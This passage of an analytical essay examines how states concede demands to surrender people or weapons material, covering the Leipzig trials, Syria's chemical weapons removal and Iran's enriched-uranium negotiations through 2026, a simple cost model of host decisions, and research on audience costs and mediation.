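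Germany offered instead to try the accused before the Reichsgericht, its supreme court, in Leipzig. The Allies agreed that same month but reserved the right to take the cases back if the trials were not genuine. In May they submitted a list of only 45 names. The formula achieved its immediate purpose, since the German government survived and no officer had to stand before a foreign court.

Between May and July 1921 the court tried twelve men in the cases the Allies had brought. The results differed sharply by accuser:

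| Accuser | Tried | Convicted | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6 | 5 | Six months to four years |
| France | 5 | 1 | Two years |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | None |

The court gave its two longest sentences to Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, officers of a submarine that had sunk a Canadian hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and then fired on the lifeboats. The judges held that an order to kill shipwrecked people was so plainly illegal that obeying it was no defence, a principle that later courts adopted. But the submarine's commander, who had given the order, was out of the court's reach, and Dithmar and Boldt escaped from prison within months. In another case, the judges acquitted a submarine commander who had sunk a hospital ship, because he had followed the navy's orders.

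British observers thought the judges had tried to be fair, and five convictions in six cases partly support that view. The French government recalled its delegation after the court acquitted General Karl Stenger, whom France accused of ordering his men to kill prisoners. In January 1922 an Allied commission recommended that Germany hand over the remaining suspects after all. Germany refused, and the Allies did not enforce the demand. French and Belgian courts convicted many of the accused in their absence, which had little effect on men living safely in Germany.

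Leipzig damaged the reputation of trial by the host's own courts because the Allies could not undo their concession. They had given up a treaty right to hundreds of suspects in return for six convictions, and the right they had reserved was useless once they were unwilling to use force. During the Second World War, Allied officials who wanted international trials repeatedly cited Leipzig as the mistake to avoid.

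The two courts differed most in whom they tried. Habré was a foreigner accused of crimes against foreigners, and although he had friends in Dakar, a conviction would not expose any Senegalese official. The men at Leipzig had served the German state, and many Germans regarded them as heroes. The judges, prosecutors and prisons were all German, and outsiders had no say in appointments. Libya's proposal to try two of its own agents over Lockerbie had the same weakness.

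In March 2015 a Chadian court convicted twenty of Habré's former security agents and sentenced seven of them to life. Some of the agents had kept working for the state under Déby, so a government can sometimes punish its own servants. But Brody says the government rushed them to trial without a proper investigation, perhaps to justify keeping two of them from the chambers in Dakar. The government also refused to let the convicted men travel to Senegal to testify against Habré.

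A requesting state can therefore accept trial in the host's courts reasonably safely when the host has no stake in an acquittal, outsiders help choose the judges, and the requesting state has a remedy it is prepared to use. By the end, Belgium met all three conditions, and its remedy was a judgment it could take back to The Hague. In 1920 the Allies met neither of the first two, and they had a remedy on paper that they were not prepared to use.

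## Surrendering weapons material instead of a person: Syria and Iran

States sometimes demand dangerous material instead of a suspect. In September 2013 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons while the United States was threatening to bomb it for using them, and in December 2015 Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Both governments relied on a friendly intermediary, an indirect route and a more dignified name for the handover, as in the cases involving people.

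### Russia's proposal to Syria

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the toll above 1,400 and blamed the forces of Bashar al-Assad, who denied responsibility. President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes.

On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that he could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that "it can't be done, obviously". His department called the remark rhetorical. Within hours Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, proposed that Syria put the weapons under international control and join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. Syria's foreign minister, Walid Muallem, was in Moscow and welcomed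 the idea the same day. The proposal was less improvised than it looked, because Obama and President Vladimir Putin had discussed something similar at a summit the week before.

Assad told Russian television on 12 September that Syria was giving up the weapons because of Russia, and that American threats had not influenced him. This is hard to believe, because his government had kept the weapons for decades and Muallem had praised Russia for trying to prevent American aggression. But Assad could present the decision as a response to an ally's suggestion, much as Qadhafi had told Libyans that he was granting a request from Mandela.

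As the treaty's 190th member, Syria could present giving up its chemical weapons as accepting a duty that nearly every other government had already accepted. Syria had long justified these weapons as a response to Israel's nuclear ones, and it could now point out that Israel had signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Kerry and Lavrov settled the terms in Geneva on 14 September, the day Syria formally submitted its accession to the treaty. Their framework gave Syria one week to list its stock and until the middle of 2014 to eliminate all of it, whereas the treaty normally allows years. Syria therefore joined on exceptional terms written by two other governments.

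On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, adopted a detailed timetable. A few hours later the Security Council unanimously made it binding in Resolution 2118. The resolution condemned the Ghouta attack without naming a culprit. It also said the Council would impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but doing so would have required another vote, which Russia could veto. These two concessions probably made Russian support possible. The second also left the American attack that the deal had just averted as the only quick penalty for cheating.

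### From Latakia to the *Cape Ray*

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients for nerve agents. A state normally destroys such a stock on its own territory, but Syria was in a civil war. Norway declined to take the chemicals, and Albania refused in November after street protests. The United States then offered to neutralise the most dangerous ones at sea, on a government cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*.

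The Syrian army drove the containers to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships began collecting them on 7 January 2014. Russian and Chinese warships helped escort the ships. The last load left on 23 June, more than four months after the deadline for removal. On 2 July a Danish ship transferred about 600 tonnes to the *Cape Ray* in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, and by 18 August the American crew had neutralised all of it in international waters. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with the rest, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that the declared stock had all been destroyed.

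Syria handed over its chemicals indirectly, as Nigeria had handed over Charles Taylor. Nigeria sent Taylor to Liberia, where United Nations troops were waiting. Syria gave its chemicals to Scandinavian crews, who passed them to the Americans in Italy. Everyone knew where the containers were going, but no American ship had to dock in Latakia to collect them.

In return for giup its weapons, Syria avoided the air strikes, but it received no money and nothing to replace the weapons. For a year, Assad was also a partner whose cooperation the great powers needed. Critics of the deal complained that losing the weapons was his only punishment for a massacre. That is largely true, although the strikes Obama was considering would not have punished him much more and would have left most of the stockpile in Syria.

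### What Syria kept back

The OPCW began finding gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

After Assad fell in December 2024, OPCW staff and the new Syrian authorities uncovered a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, which the OPCW disclosed on 26 May 2026, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation,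 as the state news agency reported in Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

Syria's new government needs no face-saving formula. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026, from the same agency) describes the bombs as leftovers of "the ousted regime", so destroying them discredits only Assad. Libya's Dbeibah had a similar advantage when he handed over Masud, who had served Qadhafi.

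The 2013 arrangement still removed some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war, where rebels or jihadists might have captured them. Its weakness was that Assad decided what to declare. A government that surrenders a stockpile can hand over most of it, collect the whole reward and keep the rest, whereas when Libya delivered two suspects, everyone could see that both had arrived.

### Iran's uranium swaps

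Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for bombs. Iran says its programme is peaceful and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich. Its opponents have therefore often tried to remove the enriched uranium without asking Iran to give up that right.

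One method is third-state custody, in which a state or body other than the host and its accusers holds what is surrendered. In October 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia. In return, Iran would receive fuel for a Tehran research reactor that makes medical isotopes. Iran balked, partly because it would have had to give up the uranium long before the fuel arrived.

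Brazil and Turkey addressed that worry in May 2010 in a declaration they signed with Iran in Tehran. Turkey would store the 1,200 kilograms until the fuel arrived. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and Turkey would return it if the other side broke the agreement. Iran could have told its public that it had surrendered nothing. The United States rejected the plan because Iran intended to continue enriching to 20 per cent and because its stock had grown by roughly 40 per cent since October. Giving up the same 1,200 kilograms would now have left Iran with about enough uranium for a bomb after further enrichment. These objections were sound, but Washington might have negotiated over both the quantity and the enrichment. Instead, the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

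The exchange finally took place under the nuclear agreement of July 2015, which limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. Iran could dilute the excess or sell it abroad for natural uranium. On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Iranian officials reported receiving well over a hundred tonnes of natural uranium in exchange, part of it from Kazakhstan with Norwegian help. Iran received a larger reward on 16 January 2016, when the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

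Calling the transfer a sale helped Iran, because a country that sells uranium at market prices is acting as a nuclear supplier rather than a defendant. Russia was a convenient buyer because it had built Iran's only nuclear power station and already had so much weapons material that eleven tonnes of reactor-grade uranium made no difference to its military power.

The uranium Iran had swapped stayed in Russia even after President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. But Iran still had its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and from 2019 it built a new and more dangerous stock. The IAEA estimated that before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, as reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

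### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025, with Oman as mediator. Israel attacked Iran that June, two days before the next scheduled round, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Talks resumed in February 2026. On 28 February, two days after a session in Geneva, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. The table lists the main proposals for Iran's uranium in 2025 and 2026.

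| Date | Who proposed it | What would happen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Iran, according to an Iranian news outlet | The highly enriched stock would go to a third country, after Congress had approved a deal and lifted sanctions | The American envoy reportedly welcomed the plan, but within weeks Iran wanted to keep the stock at home |
| May 2025 | Iran, according to unnamed officials | Iran would enrich uranium jointly with Arab states, with American investment | The American envoy denied discussing it |
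| Around June 2025 | The United States, reportedly | A regional consortium would take over enrichment, and Iran could enrich a little until it opened | Iran rejected the offer |
| From June 2025 | Russia | Russia would take the highly enriched stock | Iran told Russia in November 2026 that the stock would stay |
| February 2026 | Iran | Iran would dilute the 60 per cent uranium in return for an end to all sanctions | The United States reportedly demanded delivery of all enriched uranium to America |
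| May 2026 | The United States, reportedly | Iran would deliver 400 kilograms to America | The June memorandum omitted the demand |
| June 2026 | Both governments | Iran would at least dilute the stock on site, under the IAEA | They never completed a final deal |
| October 2026 | The United States, according to press reports | Part of the stock would leave Iran | Iran refused |

The joint proposals concerned future enrichment, so they would not by themselves have disposed of the uranium Iran already had. They were still valuable to Iran, because as a partner in a regional company it would not have given up enrichment. Iran and the United States disagreed about where the company would operate. Iran wanted to keep enriching on its own soil, while the American version would eventually have ended enrichment there.

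Dilution, or down-blending, means mixing highly enriched uranium with lower-grade uranium until the mixture is unsuitable for a bomb. According to DeCamp's *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Oman's foreign minister told American media the day before the war that Iran had offered to do this. On 12 June, after more than three months of conflict, Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026) relayed an Axios report that Trump now accepted dilution inside Iran as one possible solution.

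The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. An American official read its fourteen points to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) transcribes them. The two sides agreed to work out a mechanism for the stockpile, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the United States promised to end its naval blockade, let Iran sell oil at once and release frozen Iranian funds. It also promised to end all sanctions on an agreed schedule and work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Most of these American promises offered payment or an end to coercion rather than a way to save face.

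The dilution clause, by contrast, let both governments claim success. CNA's *Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal, says US* (2026) reported that American officials called it "a major, major win". Iran could say that the uranium was staying in the country and that it had offered as much before the war. But the word "minimum" allowed the United States to ask for more later, which it was reportedly doing by October.

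The memorandum collapsed before anyone could test the clause. Fighting over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz resumed within weeks, and the sixty-day deadline for a final deal passed. Analysts blamed conflicting readings of the text, according to *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026), an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post. Vague wording had also caused trouble after the Lockerbie handover, but by then the suspects were already in the Netherlands, whereas Iran had not diluted any of its enriched uranium when the memorandum collapsed.

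### Iran's position in late 2026

Mohsen Rezaei, who became Iran's security chief in August, has ruled out removing the uranium. In October he called it a national asset, and in an interview publicised on 11 November he said Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so. Two days earlier, Russia's ambassador in Tehran had said Russia's offer to take the material still stood (RT, *Россия сохранила предложение вывезти высокообогащённый уран из Ирана*, 2026). Rezaei also said Iran wanted the uranium as fuel for nuclear-powered ships and submarines it is designing, according to the Russian magazine article *Иран не согласится на вывоз обогащенного урана за рубеж* (Церковный, 2026).

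Iran was more flexible in April 2025, if the reports of its three-step plan are right. Since then its opponents have attacked it twice while talks were under way, and the second attack killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Mullah Omar's position on bin Laden hardened in the same way after the American missile strikes of August 1998. An attack makes it much harder for a host to send something to a friendly state as a favour, because the public will see the transfer as obedience whatever the government calls it. Iran also has a further reason to refuse, because it shipped out one stock under the 2015 agreement and then lost the sanctions relief it had received in return when the agreement collapsed.

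Iran could still compromise by diluting its uranium on site, which would keep to the letter of Rezaei's promise that none will leave the country. The obstacle is inspection, because the IAEA has been unable to establish how much of the stock survived the bombing or where it is, and Iran opposes letting the inspectors back in. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that disagreement over the stockpile had stalled the talks. Qatar and Pakistan are still mediating.

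### What an object makes possible

An object can be destroyed, and often that is all the requesting state wants. The United States had no use for Syria's chemicals, so nobody had to agree on a permanent custodian. Destruction can also take place on the host's own territory, which makes dilution in Iran the counterpart of a trial in the host's own courts. It is a safer concession for the accuser than the Leipzig trials were, because inspectors can measure diluted uranium, whereas the Allies had to rely on German judges. But destruction settles the matter only if the host has no hidden reserve and cannot make more. Assad had a reserve, and Iran kept its centrifuges after 2015. (The condition is harder still to meet for the weights of an AI model, a file that anyone who holds it can copy.)

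A negotiator can also offer a substitute for weapons material, which was impossible with a person such as Megrahi. Iran could give up enriched uranium and receive reactor fuel or natural uranium for its industry in return. Such an offer also tests whether a government wants the material for the reason it gives. If Iran wants its 60 per cent uranium only for ships it has not yet built, a guarantee of naval fuel when they are ready ought to interest it. If it wants the uranium as a deterrent or a bargaining counter, no supply of fuel will replace it. Syria's chemical weapons were a deterrent, which may be why nobody offered Assad a substitute and why he kept some of them.

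A country that receives weapons material, unlike one that receives a person, may gain a military capability. The Netherlands became no more powerful by holding two Libyan suspects, but a country without nuclear weapons that took in 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be close to having them, and its neighbours would object. The problem also arose with Syria. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons from anyone, so Resolution 2118 had to authorise other states to take Syria's for destruction.

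This shortens the list of possible custodians for Iran's stock. Turkey was plausible in 2010 because the uranium was low-enriched and IAEA observers could have monitored it there. For uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the natural candidates are states that already have large nuclear arsenals. Sending it to the United States would mean openly submitting to the accuser, which leaves Russia and perhaps China. Giving it to an international body would avoid this problem, and the IAEA already owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that members can buy from if their usual supplies fail. That reserve holds only low-enriched uranium, so Iran would have to dilute its stock before the IAEA could store it there.

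## What the cases show about why hosts concede

The table lists the main cases. Times run from the first demand to the handover or, if the host tried the suspect itself, to the start of the trial.

| Case | Formula | Go-between | Time taken | What the host kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, two Lockerbie suspects | Scottish court in the Netherlands | Mandela, Saudi Arabia, Annan | Over seven years | Its ban on extraditing citizens | One conviction, one acquittal |
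| Libya, Masud | None | None | Months of private requests | Little beyond American goodwill | Awaiting trial in Washington |
| Taliban, bin Laden | Several, none agreed | Saudi Arabia, Pakistan | Five years, no handover | Bin Laden, until the war | War, and the Taliban's fall |
| Nigeria, Taylor | Return to Liberia at its president's request | Liberia | 31 months from his arrival | The claim that it had answered a neighbour | Fifty-year sentence |
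| Senegal, Habré | Special court in Dakar under an African mandate | African Union | Almost ten years | The trial and most of the judges | Life sentence |
| Germany, war crimes suspects | Trial in its own supreme court | None | Fifteen months | The court and nearly all the suspects | Six convictions |
| Mexico, cartel prisoners | Transfer on national security grounds | None | Over two years for Caro Quintero | The claim that it had acted by choice | More than ninety sent |
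| Philippines, Duterte | Arrest at Interpol's request | Interpol, as messenger | Less than a day | Its stated refusal to help the ICC | On trial in The Hague |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Joining a treaty | Russia | Under ten months | An undeclared reserve | About 1,300 tonnes removed |
| Iran, uranium, 2015 | Exchange for natural uranium | Russia, as buyer | Six years | Its centrifuges | Eleven tonnes removed, later replaced |
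| Iran, uranium, 2025–26 | Dilution at home | Oman, Qatar, Pakistan | Twenty months so far | The whole stock | None yet |

These cases are well documented, but they can't show how often formulas work because they leave out hosts that refused in private. Still, the Philippines quickly surrendered Duterte, as Libya did Masud, and neither government had any reason to protect its fugitive. Mediators took part in both failed and successful negotiations.

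### A simple model

The host's decision comes down to one gain and three losses. R is the relief it expects if it yields, such as an end to sanctions or to a threat of attack. K is the value of keeping the fugitive, F is the cost of being seen to yield, and E is the harm the host expects after the handover, for example from what the suspect might say in court. The host yields when

R > K + F + E

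The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Situation | R | K | F | E | K + F + E | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demand | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 | Refuses |
| Neutral venue | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Neutral venue and trusted go-between | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Yields |
| Same offer, but a highly valued fugitive | 10 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 15 | Refuses |
| Plain demand backed by an attack | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 18 | Refuses |

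A neutral venue halves F, which leaves the host indifferent between conceding and refusing. The host concedes once a mediator it trusts persuades it that the handover is safe, which lowers E to 1. R stays at 10 throughout, so the requesting state has offered no extra relief.

No formula works when K alone exceeds R. In the fourth row, a formula that cut F and E to zero would still leave the host with a loss of 11 against a gain of 10. The requesting state would have to offer more relief or wait for K to fall, which can happen when a new government takes over, as in Masud's case.

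The last row shows how force can backfire. An attack raises R, because yielding would now stop the bombing, but it can raise F even more. Something like this probably happened to Mullah Omar after the American missile strikes of August 1998.

The model's obvious weakness is that nobody can observe these quantities, so after any refusal one can say that F must have been too high. A partial safeguard is to look at what the host bargained over before anyone knew the outcome. Libya spent months bargaining over prison conditions, which points to E. Senegal's President Wade kept stalling after donors had agreed to a budget, so money was probably never his main reason.

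F can also be negative if a leader gains support by surrendering someone, as may have been true of Marcos with Duterte. When F is negative, the rule about K is no longer strict.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Most research on how leaders lose support by backing down in public concerns threats of war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who publicly threaten force and then back down lose support at home. He thought this made public threats more believable, since a leader who did not mean to fight would be reluctant to risk that loss. A host that publicly refuses to surrender someone commits itself in a similar way.

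Historical evidence for these audience costs is hard to find. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) explains that the more a leader expects to lose by backing down, the less likely he is to make an empty threat. The most damaging retreats therefore seldom happen. The table above has the same selection bias, because a leader who would be ruined by handing over a fugitive does not do it.

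Researchers turned to survey experiments to avoid this problem. In 2007 Michael Tomz compared how Americans judged a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis with how they judged one who threatened force and then backed down. Americans approved less of the second president, and the gap in approval measures the audience cost.

Trager and Vavreck (2011) object in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare this loss of approval with the loss from going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A host government faces a similar comparison, because it may lose support either by surrendering a fugitive or by enduring another year of sanctions.

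Studies also disagree about what the public punishes. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if people dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Their experiment found that people do. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication conducted in the summer of 2021, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

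If the replication is right, people mind weakness more than inconsistency. That would make an argument like Marcos's less useful, because it reconciled Duterte's arrest with an earlier promise but did little to make the government look strong. But neither experiment was about fugitives, so this is only an inference.

Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders usually avoid clear commitments and that voters care more about the policy than about whether leaders keep their word. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

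Qadhafi, Omar and Assad did not face competitive elections. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats pay audience costs when officers or party officials can remove them, and that personal dictators are the least constrained. On this view, F should have been small for Qadhafi. Yet he took care to share responsibility for the surrender with the People's Congress and Mandela. He may have worried about rivals whom outsiders could not see, or he may have hated looking humiliated.

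### How a concession can cost less

Experiments also suggest how a leader can concede without losing much support. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. Compared with a bare concession, approval was higher when the leader accepted United Nations mediation, cited the economic costs of war, appealed to China's peaceful identity or promised to use economic sanctions instead of force. But approval was lower, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats.

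The side making the demand can also make it easier for the host to concede. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) found that a counterthreat, reassurance and an appeal to a norm each made backing down less damaging for an opponent. The counterthreat result seems to conflict with the Chinese survey. The difference may come from the audiences or the scenarios, so a requesting state should not count on a threat making surrender easier. Reassurance and norms look safer. Libya received reassurance about prison conditions, and Syria could cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a norm.

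It also matters who seems to have proposed the compromise. Brutger (2020), in *The Power of Compromise*, found in survey experiments that leaders lose less approval, or none, when they propose a compromise themselves. Libya's representative at the United Nations similarly treated the August 1998 offer as a concession to an Arab and African proposal.

A requesting state can undo the effect of a face-saving formula by claiming victory. Koo and Quek found that the Chinese government could de-escalate more easily if it described the outcome as a win, but that America could undermine this by claiming a win too, even if America was the one backing down. American officials' boasts about the June 2026 memorandum probably did not help Iran's leaders defend it at home.

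### Courts and mediators as political cover

A court can give a leader an excuse for a concession that would look weak if he made it voluntarily. Allee and Huth tested this in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), using nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. Governments were more likely to choose a court or arbitration over direct negotiation when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered greatly to people at home.

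The study explains why governments go to court, not why they obey the rulings. It also concerns disputes over land, and a government that loses a border case does not hand over anyone who could testify against it. The Habré case still fits the argument well, because Sall could cite the International Court of Justice when Habré's friends objected to a trial.

A binding order gives a leader political cover only if his audience respects the body that issued it, which is why the Security Council's orders were of little use to Qadhafi.

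Mediators can play a similar part. In *Pain, pressure and political cover*, Beardsley (2010) examined international crises since the First World War and found that mediation was more likely when leaders risked a domestic backlash for seeking peace and when concessions were likely. Beardsley suggests that a mediator can blur responsibility for a disappointing result or show the public that compromise is sensible. Mandela did the latter when he asked Qadhafi to accept the trial.

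A mediator may even volunteer to take the blame. *The Power to Blame as a Source of Leverage* (Siniver, 2022) gives the example of Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, in the 1979 Rhodesia negotiations. Siniver mainly studies the reverse tactic, threatening to blame one side publicly. James Baker, the American secretary of state, used it in 1991 to get Israel and its Arab opponents to a peace conference in Madrid. Siniver concludes that it works only as a last resort, when the target believes the threat and has little bargaining power. Presidents Obama and Trump both failed with it in later Israeli-Palestinian talks.

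Blaming a host for refusing makes refusal more damaging, but it doesn't give the host a dignified way to agree. It also works only if the host cares what others think. Libya had spent years winning African and Arab support that it could lose by refusing the 1998 offer, whereas Omar had much less of a reputation abroad to protect.

Giving leaders political cover also has drawbacks. Ramirez (2018) uses a theoretical model to argue that mediators help leaders under domestic pressure by keeping talks secret and controlling the agenda, which lowers the risk of war but produces costlier settlements. In the Lockerbie case, secrecy made the victims' families more suspicious that there was an immunity deal.

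### Whom the host will believe

E depends on what the host thinks its accusers will do once they have the suspect. Arzt suggests that Libya may have feared coercion and propaganda, and also that its accusers would keep the two men as bargaining chips even after an acquittal. Amnesty International was reporting at the time that Libyan interrogators routinely tortured detainees to obtain confessions, and Arzt finds it unsurprising that Qadhafi expected others to do something similar.

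Buzard and Horne's *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of fear. In the model, each side can make a concession to show that it wants to cooperate, but it concedes too little because it worries that the other will later use the concession against it. A mediator can help by guaranteeing that the promised concessions will arrive. Annan could partly do this with the suspension of sanctions, which depended on his report, but nobody could guarantee how a Scottish prosecutor would behave.

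If nobody can guarantee a promise, the host has to decide whose word to trust. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who leans towards the host can be more credible than a neutral one. One of his examples is the 1982 Falklands War. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the islands. The ruler did not believe the warning, although it was true.

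In Kydd's model, two sides are dividing something valuable. One side holds more of it and would rather keep things as they are than fight. It must decide how much to offer without knowing whether its opponent is willing to fight. A mediator has some private information about the opponent and can report it truthfully or lie. If the first side believes its opponent will fight, it offers more and war becomes less likely.

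A mediator who cares only about peace will always tell one side that its opponent is ready to fight. Since she would say this whether or not it were true, that side learns nothing from her warning. A mediator who shares some of that side's wishes does not want it to give anything away needlessly. She would tell it if she thought the opponent was bluffing, so it can believe her when she advises a concession.

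In Kydd's worked example, the first side initially puts the chance that its opponent is unwilling to fight at 50 per cent. The mediator's information is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the first side trusts her, her report moves its estimate to 60 or 40 per cent, which can be enough to change its offer. But a mediator can be too biased to be useful. If she hated concessions even more than the side she favours does, she would always tell it to stand firm, and it would learn nothing from her.

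The evidence is mixed. Kydd cites research on crises between 1918 and 1988 in which states that started a dispute did worse if they were allied to the mediator, presumably because the ally persuaded them to give ground. But he acknowledges that many of these mediators were great powers and may have used rewards and threats. His main example of success is the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic in 1999 that NATO might invade. Kydd notes a counterargument that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

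*When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) raises a more basic challenge. It shows that if a mediator learns only what the two sides tell her, both will lie to her as they would to each other, so any result she can achieve is also possible through direct talks. This applies to much of the message-carrying by United Nations officials in the Lockerbie case, which was useful mainly because Britain and the United States refused to meet Libya. It does not refute Kydd, whose mediator has her own sources, such as an intelligence service.

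Great powers may prefer a mediator with little power. Beardsley (2009), in *Intervention without leverage*, offers this as one reason weak mediators are so common. Annan's narrow mandate in the Lockerbie case fits this explanation.

Mandela fits Kydd's description better. He had publicly supported Libya's demand for a trial elsewhere, so when he recommended the Scottish court, Qadhafi could assume that he was not just repeating what Britain wanted. Unlike Kydd's mediator, who reports whether the other side will fight, Mandela was vouching for its promises. The same reasoning should still apply, because a mediator who only wanted an agreement would vouch for promises whether or not they were good.

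A friend may also want an agreement badly enough to exaggerate. If Prince Bandar told Qadhafi before the handover what he later told the press about immunity, he lowered E with a promise that nobody had authority to make.

Pakistan's warnings to Omar in September 2001 show the limits of a friendly mediator. He had good reason to believe them, yet he still refused to hand over bin Laden. Perhaps he believed the threat but preferred the risk of war to the shame of giving up his guest.

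### Did pressure alone do the work?

A sceptic could argue that hosts yield when refusal becomes too damaging, and that face-saving formulas have little effect on the decision. The best evidence for this view is that some hosts have surrendered people with little attempt to save face, as Serbia did with Milosevic in June 2001 and Libya later did with Masud.

Yugoslav law did not permit the extradition of citizens, and President Vojislav Kostunica wanted to try Milosevic at home first. The government issued a decree allowing his transfer to the United Nations war crimes tribunal in The Hague, but the constitutional court suspended it. Later that day the Serbian cabinet overrode the court, and Milosevic was in The Hague by evening. Arzt points out that a conference on more than $1.2 billion in aid was about to open. Zoran Djindjic, Serbia's prime minister, said openly that the country had lost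 ten years and could not "afford to lose another ten".

In the model, Milosevic's transfer is a case of high R and low K, since he had been the new government's enemy. Serbia could yield without reducing F, but F remained. The transfer set off a political crisis in Belgrade, and the courts struck down the decree later that year.

Lockerbie is harder to explain by pressure alone. Almost seven years of sanctions did not make Libya send the suspects to Scotland. It accepted the court in the Netherlands soon after African states threatened to abandon the sanctions, when the pressure was if anything weakening. The sanctions probably made Libya want a settlement, and the venue determined which settlement it would accept. It is impossible to tell whether Libya would have agreed without sanctions. There is no earlier case for comparison because, according to Arzt, the Security Council had never before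 used economic sanctions to make a state surrender its nationals for trial abroad.

Research on mediation also suggests that pressure and political cover can partly replace each other. Beardsley found that states seemed to need less cover for their concessions when a conflict was very damaging. In the model, raising R from 10 to 14 would make the host yield to a plain demand if the extra pressure did not also increase F. Relief from sanctions is less likely to increase F than a bombing campaign is.

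### Do formulas only delay?

Another objection is that formulas give a reluctant host something to discuss while it keeps the fugitive. Wade used the African Union's mandate this way, moving from one condition to the next for nearly six years. A host can most easily use a formula to stall when it can keep adding conditions and has no deadline, so commitments such as a named court and a date matter.

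A long negotiation does not prove that the host is stalling. Britain and the United States caused most of the delay over Lockerbie, and blaming Libya for it would make the face-saving formula look much slower than it was.

Beardsley (2008) argues in *Agreement without peace?*, a study of international crises from 1918 to 2001, that mediation makes agreement easier in the short run but can leave it less durable. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, terms that depended on outside encouragement may no longer hold.

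A suspect's handover mostly avoids this problem because it is hard to reverse. Libya could denounce Megrahi's conviction but could not take him back. The danger is in whatever remains to be done afterwards. Libya waited more than four years for the Council to lift the suspended sanctions, and Habré's victims are still waiting for the trust fund. After the agreement around its uranium shipment collapsed, Iran replaced the uranium it had shipped out. Negotiators should therefore arrange for as much as possible to happen on the day of the handover.

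### What a formula costs the requesting state

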